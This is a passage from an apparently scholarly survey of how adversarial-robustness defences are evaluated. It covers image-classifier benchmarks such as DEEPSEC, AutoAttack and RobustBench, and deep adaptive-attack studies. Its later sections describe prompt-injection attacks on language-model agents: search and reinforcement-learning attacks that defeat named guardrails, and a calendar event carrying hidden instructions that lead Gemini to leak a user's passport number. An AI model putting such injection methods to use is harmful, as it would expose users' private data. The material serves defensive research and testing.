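5. Publish the list, with the code versions and settings, before running any attacks. The designers of the defences can check the set-up at this stage, but they should not be able to withdraw once they have seen a score.

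6. Publish the exclusions. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* suggests that researchers who drop datasets from a benchmark should report the reasons in a flowchart, as clinical trials do for patients. The same chart works for defences, with a count for each reason, such as "no code", "would not run" or "attack too slow".

Excluding defences that don't run can change the conclusion substantially. Suppose that 9 of 12 randomly drawn defences run and the testers break 8 of those 9, or 89%. The share of all 12 that these attacks would have broken could be anywhere from 67% to 92%, depending on the three that nobody could run. Replacing those three with defences that install easily, without reporting it, would hide this uncertainty, and the result would apply only to defences whose code still works.

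## Running the same attacks against many defences

Once testers have chosen the defences, the quickest way to test them is to run the same attacks on all of them. Testers put the defences behind a common programming interface, fix the datasets, threat model and attack settings, run the attacks, and use a script to calculate the scores.

Using the same code and settings for every defence removes many of the differences that make published scores hard to compare. For example, two papers may let the attacker change an image by different amounts, or may implement the same attack differently. A shared test also makes it easy to add defences later, and it exposes the weakest ones without any work tailored to them. Other researchers can also reuse the collected models. Croce and colleagues used the models from their leaderboard to show that most robust classifiers are less confident than their accuracy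 justifies.

But a mistake in a shared test can affect the results for every defence, as it did in DEEPSEC, a 2019 benchmark of image-classifier defences.

### The DEEPSEC dispute

Ling and colleagues rewrote 16 attacks and 13 defences to fit one platform, DEEPSEC, which they presented at the IEEE S&P conference. They concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, argued that most of the defences had 0% robust accuracy under the best attacks known at the time. He presented the critique as a poster at the same conference and also raised his objections on GitHub, where the DEEPSEC team answered several of them.

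#### Replayed attacks

Carlini's main objection was that DEEPSEC never attacked the defences directly. Ling and colleagues ran the attacks on an undefended model, saved the altered images, and gave the same images to each defended model, so the attacks used no information about the defences. A static attack normally runs on the defended model itself. PGD, for example, computes the gradient of the model it is attacking, so it produces different images for each defence even when its settings stay the same.

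In a GitHub thread, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), Carlini compared this to inventing a computer that stores the bytes of each number in an unusual order. Existing malware would fail on it, but the computer would be no more secure, because an attacker could rewrite the malware for the new byte order.

The team replied that their paper had stated early on that it assumed an attacker who knows the model but is unaware of any defence. They added that adaptive attacks depend on the attacker's skill, that nobody can prove any particular attack is the best, and that DEEPSEC's code could run attacks directly on most of the defended models. Carlini answered that the paper should then repeat its assumption about the attacker wherever it drew a general conclusion. A speaker at another security conference had already cited DEEPSEC as evidence that defences work against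 white-box attackers.

Adaptive attacks are hard to standardise, as the team said, but that doesn't explain why they replayed the ordinary attacks instead of running them. They said the code could have run these attacks on most of the defences.

#### Averages across attacks and threat models

DEEPSEC averaged over different threat models as well as over attacks. Some of the attacks limit the largest change to any pixel, some limit the number of changed pixels, and some limit the overall size of the change.

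Carlini worked out that a score of 60% meant an attacker would fail 60% of the time if they chose among these three limits at random, with probabilities of 50%, 5% and 45%, and then picked a random attack of that type. No real attacker would choose attacks this way. On CIFAR-10, a defence called NAT had the highest average, although earlier attacks had left it with lower accuracy than PGD adversarial training under every measure of the size of the change.

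#### Faulty re-implementations

Several of the rewritten attacks were much weaker than the originals. DEEPSEC reported that FGSM, a one-step attack, succeeded on 30.4% of handwritten digits, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. Another attack, JSMA, had a success rate of 76% in DEEPSEC and 95% in an existing public implementation. PGD reached 82.4%, compared with 100% in earlier work.

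Ling and colleagues also implemented PGD adversarial training incorrectly. The original method trains only on altered images, but they mixed in unaltered ones. They used a smaller network than the method requires, and trained it on the digits for 20 passes through the data instead of 83. DEEPSEC found that a simpler form of adversarial training worked better, which contradicted earlier results.

In the thread *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (2019), the team admitted that they had mixed the images carelessly, but thought this should not weaken the defence. They defended the small network and short training, saying that all their models shared these settings and that tuning each defence separately might be unfair. Aleksander Madry, one of the method's inventors, replied that mixing in unaltered images does make models less robust. He accepted that comparing defences on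 a fixed network with a fixed amount of training could be fair, provided that testers retuned the method's other settings to match. Otherwise, identical settings favour whichever defence they suit.

#### Excessive limits and missing error bars

DEEPSEC let the attacker change each colour value in CIFAR-10 by 10% or 20% of its range, which is about 26 or 51 steps out of 255. Most studies allow about 8 steps. One of DEEPSEC's tests allowed changes of up to 60%, although 50% is enough to turn any picture solid grey.

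The team responded in *Epsilon values studied are too large to be meaningful* (2019) that the literature had no standard epsilon value, that an influential 2015 paper had used 10%, and that the larger values were only for comparison. Carlini replied that other papers with high limits had studied a range of them. A single very high limit is unfair to a model trained to withstand 8 steps.

Some of the results should have alerted the testers to a problem. Carlini noticed that an attacker was less likely to succeed on the digits with a limit of 60% than with a limit of 20%. This should be impossible for a competent attack, since every change that fits the smaller limit also fits the larger one.

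DEEPSEC also made a weak attack called LLC look better than its stronger successor, ILLC. Against PGD adversarial training, LLC had a success rate of 39% and ILLC 16.3%. But the benchmark calculated each rate using only the images that had already fooled the undefended model, which numbered 134 for LLC and 1,000 for ILLC. So LLC fooled the defended model on about 52 images and ILLC on 163.

Finally, DEEPSEC gave no error bars. Carlini ran its version of FGSM 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With that much variation, two single runs of the same attack would differ by more than 9.6 points about a third of the time, so many of the differences in DEEPSEC's tables could be due to chance. Averaging the 16 runs reduces the random error to 1.7 points, but the average is still about half of what a correct version of the attack achieved.

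### Which errors came from breadth

Some of these errors are typical of attempts to test many defences with limited effort. Running 16 attacks on 13 defences takes up to 208 attack runs per dataset, while replaying saved images takes only 16. Reimplementing 29 methods leaves little time to check each one against the original. Carlini examined four of the attacks and one of the defences, and found at least one significant flaw in each. Using one network, one training schedule and the same limits for every defence also saves work. With such a large table of results, it is tempting to summarise them with an average.

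Other errors, including the wrong training data, the missing error bars and the success rates computed from different sets of images, could just as easily occur in a study of one defence. Errors in the attacks do more damage when a study covers many defences, because one weak attack can inflate the scores of all 13.

Testers can avoid most of this without giving up breadth. CleverHans, a public library, already had correct versions of everything Carlini examined. DEEPSEC could have run them on each defended model and reported the worst case for each input. That would have taken more computation but little extra expert time. It would still have missed the flaws in defences that only an adaptive attack can break.

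The *DEEPSEC* team last changed the code in May 2019, according to the open-source software index ecosyste.ms. Fifteen reported issues were still open in August 2024.

### AutoAttack

The four attacks that Croce and Hein ran in 2020 form a package called AutoAttack. It runs on the defended model itself, and testers don't have to choose any settings. The table shows each attack's results on the 49 deterministic models in the study.

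| Attack | How it searches | Models on which it beat the published evaluation | Largest shortfall behind the best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD with an automatic step size and the usual loss | 21 | 89 points |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | The same, with a loss that ignores the scale of the model's outputs | 45 | under 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake | 39 | 59 points |
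| Square Attack | Tries random changes without using gradients | 17 | 70 points |

The first two attacks correct weaknesses in ordinary PGD. PGD's fixed step size can be too large to settle on a good change or too small to find one. APGD starts with large steps and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image found so far.

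The usual loss function, cross-entropy, has a different problem. When a classifier gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero. A designer can cause this by accident, since multiplying all of a classifier's outputs by 1,000 leaves its answers unchanged but makes it look far more certain. Croce and Hein therefore used the difference of logits ratio:

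DLR = −(z_y − the highest other score) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the model's score for the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are its highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. The targeted version aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. It broke the CIFAR-10 model described earlier, which had seemed almost 90% robust.

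Square Attack is useful when a defence disrupts the gradient. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported on only 17 of the 49 models, but these included all nine models for handwritten digits.

AutoAttack counts a defence as failing on an image if any of its attacks succeeds. In the leaderboard's version, each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on, so weak defences take little computation to test. On the models that Scionis and colleagues held back for testing, AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image under the usual limit on how much each pixel can change, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model.

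Croce and Hein's AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy of 48 of the 49 models, 13 of them by more than 10 points and 8 by more than 30. For the other model, the result was within 0.03 points of the published figure, and its designers had run an attack with 180 restarts that required much more computation. AutoAttack also lowered all nine published results for randomised defences, seven of them by more than 10 points.

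These corrections also changed the ranking. Among the CIFAR-10 models tested at the standard limit of 8 steps, the two with the highest published robust accuracy fell from 68.7% and 66.9% to 36.45% and 26.93% under AutoAttack. The third-place model fell only from 62.5% to 59.53% and took the lead. Both former leaders now ranked below an early model trained with PGD, which had 44.04%.

Running AutoAttack on every defence revealed many serious overestimates of robustness without anyone studying the defences individually. But most of the original figures were within 10 percentage points of AutoAttack's, which may themselves be too high. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

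### RobustBench

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank image-classifier defences. Croce and colleagues keep separate leaderboards for different threat models and use the limits that the designers trained against. They rerun each evaluation themselves, and new entries need a public paper and a copy of the trained model. If designers supply only their own AutoAttack results, the leaderboard marks the entry as unverified.

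The leaderboard also marks defences trained on extra data, which can improve both clean and robust accuracy. Readers can then compare training methods without mistaking the benefit of more data for that of a better method.

The rules exclude several kinds of defence that AutoAttack tests badly. It may still test an admitted defence badly, so the software gives a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. An attack without access to the model's internals should not succeed where attacks with access have failed, so such a drop suggests that the gradients are misleading.

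k-Winners-Take-All triggered the warning because Square Attack was the most successful of the four attacks against it. Restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced robust accuracy further, from 18.50% to 7.40%. In 2021 this was the only model on the leaderboard with a warning. The warning would not appear for a defence that defeats all four attacks, because Square Attack would then do no better than the others.

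Outsiders can submit results from stronger attacks, which appear in a separate column as the best known robust accuracy. A broad benchmark can therefore include occasional deep tests without attacking every defence in the same depth. However, the ranking then compares defences that have been tested unequally, because popular or suspicious-looking models are likely to receive more outside attacks.

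For the leading models, stronger attacks made almost no difference. The best CIFAR-10 entry in 2021 had 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% after the model's designers added another attack. All the best entries were trained with variants of adversarial training, which leaves the gradient usable, so AutoAttack is well suited to testing them.

#### The leaderboard now

*VanillaBench* (July 2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standard benchmark of adversarial robustness. A model from 2023 reached 71.07% on CIFAR-10, about 4.5 points above the 2021 leader. This gain is small compared with the overestimates of 30 points or more that AutoAttack found in 2020, but it is much more likely to reflect a real improvement.

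*VanillaBench* criticises the leaderboard for leaving out undefended models. Readers can see a defended model's clean accuracy but not how much the defence lowered it. The newest robust models have come closer to the clean accuracy of ordinary ones, but a substantial gap remains, especially on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes compared with ten in CIFAR-10.

Croce and colleagues also warn that a good score does not make a model safe to deploy. An attacker outside the laboratory does not have to stay within a limit on pixel changes.

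### Choosing attacks for a fixed number of queries

AutoAttack runs the same procedure on every defence, and testers cannot easily adjust it for a smaller or larger budget. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed sets of attacks for budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. These attacks search for the smallest change that fools the model, so one test gives robust accuracy at every limit on the size of the change.

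To choose the attacks, they used a measure from AttackBench, an earlier benchmark that compares attacks. AttackBench runs a pool of attacks on each image and keeps the smallest successful change any of them finds. If three attacks need changes of 5, 7 and 9 steps, the result for that image is 5. The results for all the images form the "attack frontier", a curve showing the lowest robust accuracy the pool achieves at each limit on the size of the change.

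An attack's optimality score measures how close its curve comes to this frontier. The score is the area between clean accuracy and the attack's curve across the range of limits, divided by the corresponding area for the frontier. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 100%.

Scionis and colleagues used a greedy procedure to combine attacks:

1. Start with no attacks.
2. For each attack, consider giving it more queries, in steps of 100.
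3. Calculate how much each change would raise the average optimality score on a set of training models, and divide by the extra queries.
4. Make the change with the largest gain per query.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out or no change helps.

Suppose 400 more queries would let one attack raise the score by 2 points, while 100 more would let another raise it by 1 point. The procedure gives the queries to the second attack, because that attack raises the score twice as much per query. The procedure can also use queries to restart an attack from a random point or aim it at a particular wrong class.

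Under the usual limit on the largest pixel change, 2,400 of the first 4,000 queries went to a version of APGD with the DLR loss. The larger attack sets include the smaller ones, so a tester can begin with 4,000 queries and extend the same run later.

#### Results on 13 new models

Scionis and colleagues used 17 models to choose the attacks, then tested them on 13 others. The average optimality scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the chosen attacks worked about as well on the new models. The table compares the 12,000-query sets with AutoAttack on the 13 new models.

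| What the threat model limits | Matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve | Matched or beat it at the standard limit | Average robust accuracy at the standard limit, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |
| Overall size of the change | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| Sum of all the changes | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |

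A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. Most researchers limit the largest change to any pixel, and under that limit AutoAttack was still slightly better at the standard setting. The new attacks are more useful under the other limits and for someone who wants the whole curve.

Tripling the query budget from 4,000 to 12,000 also made little difference under the most common limit, raising the average optimality score from 99.29% to 99.57%. The smallest set was already close to the best this pool of attacks could do, so most of the additional computation would be better used on other defences or new kinds of attack.

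The optimality score cannot measure how far the whole pool is from the strongest possible attack. All the attacks use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks do not properly test defences that hide or disrupt gradients. A defence of this kind could defeat every attack in the pool, and the attacks would then score close to 100% even though a different kind of attack might break the defence at once.

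Building the frontier also requires running every attack in the pool on the reference models first, and the query budget does not include this computation.

### How rankings move with the permitted change

A leaderboard that tests models at only one limit can hide large differences at other limits. For example, one model may have 60% robust accuracy at 8 steps but fall sharply by 12, while another has 55% at 8 steps and declines slowly. Scionis and colleagues recalculated AutoAttack's rankings at ten limits. With a limit on the overall size of the change, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences changed rank by at least five places. With a limit on the change to each pixel, all ten ImageNet defences changed rank by at least two.

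Some of this movement is unsurprising because robust accuracy approaches clean accuracy as the limit approaches zero, so a ranking at a very small limit mostly shows which model is most accurate without an attacker. When the limit applied to each pixel, they found only one pair of models that changed places at limits above the standard one.

Changing the type of limit can matter more. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under a limit on the change to each pixel ranked 16th of 20 under a limit on the overall size of the change. Its designers had trained it for the first kind of attack, so the lower ranking does not contradict their claim, but it is evidence against calling the model the most robust in general.

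To avoid choosing one limit, Scionis and colleagues rank defences by the whole area under their curves. They divide each area by that of an imaginary defence that does as well on each image as the best real defence for that image. Adding a model to the pool can change all the scores but not the order of the existing models, because every area is divided by the same number. In six of eight combinations of dataset and type of limit, the order was identical at all three query budgets.

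Summarizing the whole curve in one number is convenient, but it gives weight to limits that a particular user may not care about. Someone worried only about invisible changes would learn more from the curve itself.

Testers can also use the smaller budgets to reject a defence early. Suppose a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an old defence's curve after 12,000. Further queries can only lower the new curve, so the new defence will lose this comparison, and the testers can save 8,000 queries per image. Scionis and colleagues would then reject the new defence. But both curves are upper bounds, so the comparison shows only which defence scores better under these attacks.

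### A broad test of graph networks

Broad studies are still appearing in areas where testing is less standardised. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks on four undefended graph neural networks and eight or nine defended ones (the paper gives both numbers), using six datasets and about 453,000 training runs.

The total is large mainly because they tested many settings. They attacked the networks before and after training, allowed between one and five changes to the graph, and repeated the tests on five random splits of the data with three runs each. They also tuned every network on clean data before attacking it, as a developer would.

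These precautions changed the results. Tuning altered one attack's success rate on one type of network by 15 percentage points on average. Most earlier studies chose 40 members of the graph to attack without considering how many connections each had. Ngo and colleagues deliberately included well-connected members and found that attacks on them succeeded only 5% to 28% of the time, even without a defence. Earlier studies may therefore have made the attacks look too strong.

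The type of data had a similar effect. Nettack was the best attack on undefended networks when connected members usually belonged to the same class, with an average rank of 1.64 out of seven. When they usually belonged to different classes, its average rank was 5.48, the second worst. Researchers who tested only on same-class data would therefore have recommended the wrong attack for the other kind.

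Ngo and colleagues also included a very simple attack that uses the members' features and number of connections to choose which connections to change. On the same-class datasets, it was the worst of the seven attacks against undefended networks. Yet it had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 tests in which the attacker changed the graph after a defended network had been trained. The more elaborate attacks may have lost their advantage because their changes were chosen using a stand-in network that was the same for every defence. If so, the defences may look strong partly for the same reason as in DEEPSEC.

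Somebody should check how a defence achieved its score, even when the score is perfect. GNNGuard, the best defence on the same-class datasets, cut attack success to 0% on a dataset called Chameleon. It did this by deleting every connection in the graph. That removed everything the attacker could exploit, but it also meant the network could learn nothing from the connections.

On a graph of about 169,000 nodes, only three of the seven attacks and two of the undefended networks finished within the 120-hour limit. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how defences perform on graphs as large as those that companies use.

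Ngo and colleagues left out attacks designed around each defence's mechanism, because they wanted to study attackers who do not know which defence they face. They did optimise one existing attack directly against the defended networks, but this made little difference. The attacks that Mujkanovic and colleagues redesigned for each graph defence had a much larger effect. Running a standard attack directly on the defended model corrects DEEPSEC's worst mistake, but it may miss a weakness that someone would find by studying how the defence works.

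## Attacking a few defences in depth

Finding such a weakness usually takes a separate investigation of each defence, so testers in a deep study choose a handful of defences and build an attack for each. Tramèr and colleagues described thirteen of these investigations from start to finish, including failed attempts. Earlier papers had usually shown only the final attack, so readers learned that one defence was broken but not how to test the next.

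### How a deep study works

Tramèr and colleagues went through roughly the same steps with each defence:

1. Read the paper, looking for reasons why the defence might fail and for results that seem odd.
2. Read the code, which may not do quite what the paper describes.
3. Write down hypotheses about the weak point.
4. Choose an objective, the number that the attack will try to raise. A higher value should always bring the attacker closer to success.
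5. Run the simplest attack that tests the hypothesis.
6. If the attack fails, find out why, then revise the hypothesis or the objective and try again.

They kept their attacks simple because it is easier to see why a simple attack has failed.

For example, they studied a defence called Ensemble Diversity, which trains several networks together to differ in which wrong classes they rate as most likely, so a change that fools one network should be less likely to fool the others. Its designers reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each colour value by about 2.5 steps out of 255.

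The designers had tried many attacks, but three of them were so similar that if one failed, the others probably would too. Two results also looked wrong. At a higher limit, the ensemble seemed more robust than one of the best adversarially trained models, and PGD did worse than an almost identical attack that starts from the original image instead of a random point.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attacks had stopped too early. The designers had allowed only ten steps, each a tenth of the permitted change, so an attack starting from the original image could reach the limit only by moving in the same direction every time. Tramèr's team changed the attack a little at a time, using the designers' own trained networks.

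| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| The designers' PGD, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several attempts with the different attack | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps changed nothing. The last few images needed the Brendel & Bethge attack, which starts from a heavily altered image that the model already gets wrong and works back towards the original. The designers could not have used this attack, because it came out after their paper, but they could have found most of the problem by running PGD for longer with larger steps.

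More effort alone would not have defeated The Odds are Odd, a defence that adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the classifier's scores change suspiciously. The paper reported that the defence detected 71.4% of attacks. Ordinary PGD makes the classifier unusually confident in the wrong answer, which the defence can detect. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change have the opposite problem, because a little noise can undo them.

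Tramèr and colleagues therefore changed the objective, altering each image until the classifier's scores matched its scores for an unaltered picture of another class. The defence detected only 17% of these attacks, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged over the noise at each step, the defence detected none.

### Thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020

Athalye and colleagues had done a similar study in 2018. They examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, leaving out those with mathematical proofs. Seven relied on missing or misleading gradients, and the study's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The better of the other two was adversarial training with PGD, which kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

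Designers responded by testing their defences more carefully. Almost no designers used adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether these tests were good enough.

They chose defences from ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS that clearly illustrated an idea. They took only one of any two defences that shared an idea or seemed likely to fail for the same reason, though some of their choices turned out to fail in similar ways. They state that they did not cherry-pick the results they present.

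The percentages in this table are robust accuracy unless it says otherwise.

| Defence | Main idea | Original evaluation | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest values in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | Rejects images whose scores shift under noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | None detected |
| Generative classifiers | Tries to reconstruct the image under each possible class | Above 0% even with very large changes | Every attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 |
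| Sparse Fourier transform | Compresses the image first | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed | About 15 changed pixels typically enough, as with no defence |
| Rethinking softmax cross-entropy | Trains with a different loss function | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Gives each of several networks a different yes-or-no task | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Trains networks to disagree | 48% | 0% |
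| EMPIR | Combines networks of different numerical precision | 13.5%, at a higher limit | 1.5% |
| Temporal dependency | Compares transcripts of part and all of a recording | Some attacks failed even with no limit on the change | Every attack succeeded, with slightly more distortion than with no defence |
| Mixup inference | Blends the image with other images | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 50% | 32% |
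| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains a detector for each class | 30% and 55% (two versions) | 11% and 37% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | Rejects images that are too sensitive to noise or too hard to attack further | Attacks succeeded about 32% of the time at best in one test | 0%, with no attacks detected |

Ten of the thirteen defences failed almost completely. The other three kept some robustness, but not much more than simpler methods provide. Mixup inference starts from an adversarially trained model that has 42.5% robust accuracy by itself, and adds about one point. ME-Net did worse than adversarial training alone, which gives the same kind of network over 40% robust accuracy, probably because its designers had trained it against an attack that was too weak.

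The team contacted the designers of all thirteen defences. Twelve groups replied, and all twelve confirmed that the attacks worked.

Tramèr and colleagues say that no single attack would have been enough for every defence. Ensemble Diversity, for example, needed a longer attack, and The Odds are Odd needed a different objective. AutoAttack has been used on four of the thirteen defences, and it only partly broke two that the custom attacks broke completely. It cannot be applied directly to defences that detect and reject attacks.

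They also argue that for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. Many of the designers had borrowed an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without working out how to change it. An attack adapted to the old defence is just another static attack when used against the new one.

### Twelve language-model defences

Nasr and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They released the work in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They chose twelve defences of four types. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter its inputs or outputs, and some rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

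They had four families of attack and used whichever they expected to work best on each defence:

- Gradient attacks estimate which changes to the wording would make the unwanted answer more likely. They were unreliable, and the team used them on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks, rewarding it for those that come closer to success.
- Search asks a language model to improve on the most promising earlier attempts. A second model scores each new attempt, and the process repeats.
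- Human attackers took part in an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The designers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. This table gives the results for seven of the defences on AgentDojo tasks, with an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025.

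| Defence | Static attack | Search attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard held up best, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign is a model trained to ignore injected instructions. Its designers had reported a 2% attack success rate, but search raised it to 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised safety prompt, and every time against the other three: Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which both train the model on attacks, and Data Sentinel, a hidden check.

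Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had found much the same a few months earlier in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences for agents and bypassed all of them, with attack success rates consistently above 50%.

### One system in depth

A company can also concentrate on its own product. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind repeatedly attacked its Gemini models and used the results to train later versions.

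One experiment tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0. The attacker hid instructions in a calendar event to make the model leak the user's passport number. The researchers first optimised each of three automated attacks against the undefended model and replayed the result on each defence. They then optimised each attack again with the defence in place. The table gives the success rate of the best of the three attacks.

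| Defence | Replayed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of attacks in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| A warning after the untrusted text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Blocking improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Asking Gemini to check its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| A second model that compares the response with the untrusted text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
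| A second model that compares the response with the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Two of the defences did better against the adaptive attacks than against the old one. Shi and colleagues suspect that these defences gave the search misleading feedback, much as some image defences produce misleading gradients. A real attacker could still use the old attack, so the defence that compares the response with the untrusted text fails at least 68.2% of the time. Reporting only the adaptive result would have made this defence look far stronger. A deep study should therefore keep the simple attacks and count whichever attack does best.

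The team tested the undefended model in twelve scenarios but the defences in only one, because of the computation required. One adaptive attack took 175,263 queries.

Google's researchers then trained Gemini 2.5 partly on successful attacks. On a set of 1,799 prompts built to attack Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. But when they optimised new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the best one succeeded 53.6% of the time in an email scenario and 94.6% in the calendar scenario. Developers who test a new model only on attacks saved from the old one can therefore overestimate its robustness. Google has since replaced both models.

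### Why deep results are hard to compare

The result of a deep study depends on who carries it out. Nasr and colleagues compared search with human attackers in 29 scenarios that both had tried. Search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries, while in every scenario at least one person succeeded. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, only about two scenarios more than search, and the other two did worse than search.

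The comparison is not entirely fair, because hundreds of people could try a scenario while search had only one run. Still, a benchmark that had hired only one of these three people would have reported that several defences survived, even though somebody else could break them.

Success rates among volunteers can be even more misleading. In one challenge, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against an undefended model and 23.8% against the same model with PromptGuard. This is probably because different people took part or because they had learned from the undefended version, not because PromptGuard made the model easier to attack. Nasr and colleagues note that inexperienced entrants and people who submit the same thing repeatedly can lower the average.

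The scores also come from different experiments. Tramèr and colleagues attacked each defence under its own threat model, so Ensemble Diversity's 0% and Mixup inference's 43.9% were measured under different limits on how much the attacker could change the image. With language models, the underlying model can matter more than the defence. The search attack succeeded against Spotlighting 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 47% on GPT-5 Mini. Readers can compare each defence's score with its original claim, but they can't use the scores to rank the defences.

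Readers also can't infer much about defences that the testers left out. Nasr and colleagues skipped defences such as CaMeL, which make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material. The attacks would almost always have failed against these defences in the chosen scenarios, because injected text cannot change a plan that the agent has already made. There was a reason to leave them out, since they suit only some tasks, but without them, breaking all twelve tested defences does not show that every kind of defence fails.

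### Unequal depth in one comparison

Some papers test one defence in depth and the others lightly, then put all the results in one table. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, October 2026) did this with a defence for agents. The defence sets limits for each task, such as who may receive an email and how many actions the agent should need. It blocks actions that break the explicit limits and makes the agent reconsider when it does more than expected.

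They optimised attacks against RATION and then replayed them unchanged on seven other defences. The strongest of these attacks against RATION used search and succeeded 15.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the benchmark's static attacks. The same search-based attacks succeeded 28.5% to 40.4% of the time against six of the other defences and 14.5% of the time against the seventh, Tool Filter.

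In this case, the unequal testing worked against RATION. Attacks optimised for each of the other defences except Tool Filter would probably succeed more often, which would increase RATION's lead over those six. The comparison with Tool Filter could go either way, but Tool Filter is much less useful. Under the static attacks, the agent completed only 16.2% of its tasks with Tool Filter, compared with 79.2% with RATION. The order of the seven other defences means little, because it mostly reflects how well attacks on RATION transfer to them.

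The opposite arrangement, using the strongest published attack on each defence, would be more misleading. The newest defence would tend to rank first because researchers have had the least time to attack it. A benchmark should therefore report the attack effort next to each score.

Du and colleagues also tried a handwritten adaptive attack, which succeeded only 0.6% of the time against RATION. But the attack was weak even against an agent with no defence, where it succeeded only 9.0% of the time, compared with 42.3% for the static attacks.

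Most of the successful attacks on RATION changed the descriptions of the agent's tools, which its threat model assumes an attacker cannot do. When a safeguard restored the original descriptions, the search-based attack succeeded only 1.2% of the time. Successes that relied on changed descriptions were not breaks, so testers need to sort them out by hand before reporting a rate. Testers should still report them separately, because anyone deploying RATION would have to protect those descriptions.

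### When to stop

Deciding when to stop attacking a failing defence is fairly easy. Tramèr and colleagues, who did not aim to reduce every defence to 0%, stopped attacking Mixup inference once it had fallen to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the underlying model. They thought more attempts would lower it further, but they had already shown that the defence added almost nothing, and each attempt took a lot of computation.

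Testers often stop attacking an unbroken defence when the attack no longer improves, which is risky. PGD levelled off at 10% against Ensemble Diversity, and a different attack then helped bring that figure to zero. The search attack used by Nasr and colleagues usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, but people found successful attacks in all nine of the scenarios where it failed. Against Data Sentinel, their reinforcement-learning attack made almost no progress at first, then improved suddenly partway through training, so a tester who had stopped early would have reported a strong defence.

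It is better to stop attacking a defence when there is also a plausible explanation for its remaining robustness. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected asymmetrical adversarial training to withstand their attacks, because its designers seemed to have done everything right. They then noticed that the original attack objective raised the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although an attacker needs to fool only one. Correcting this flaw lowered the robust accuracy of the defence's two versions to 11% and 37%.

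They stopped there for several reasons. The defence was simple and showed no sign of disrupting the gradient. Its detectors behaved like those of other models known to be robust. The attack was also simple, so it was less likely to contain a mistake. Doubling the number of steps and trying ten random starting points lowered accuracy by only one more point. Together, these are much stronger evidence than a curve that has levelled off.

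Their best attack on ME-Net reduced the version without adversarial training to 15% accuracy. To find out why it did no better, they removed the step that deletes and reconstructs pixels and attacked the classifier alone. They still could not get its accuracy below 10%. The classifier itself was therefore somewhat robust, and a better way round the reconstruction step was unlikely to lower the accuracy much further.

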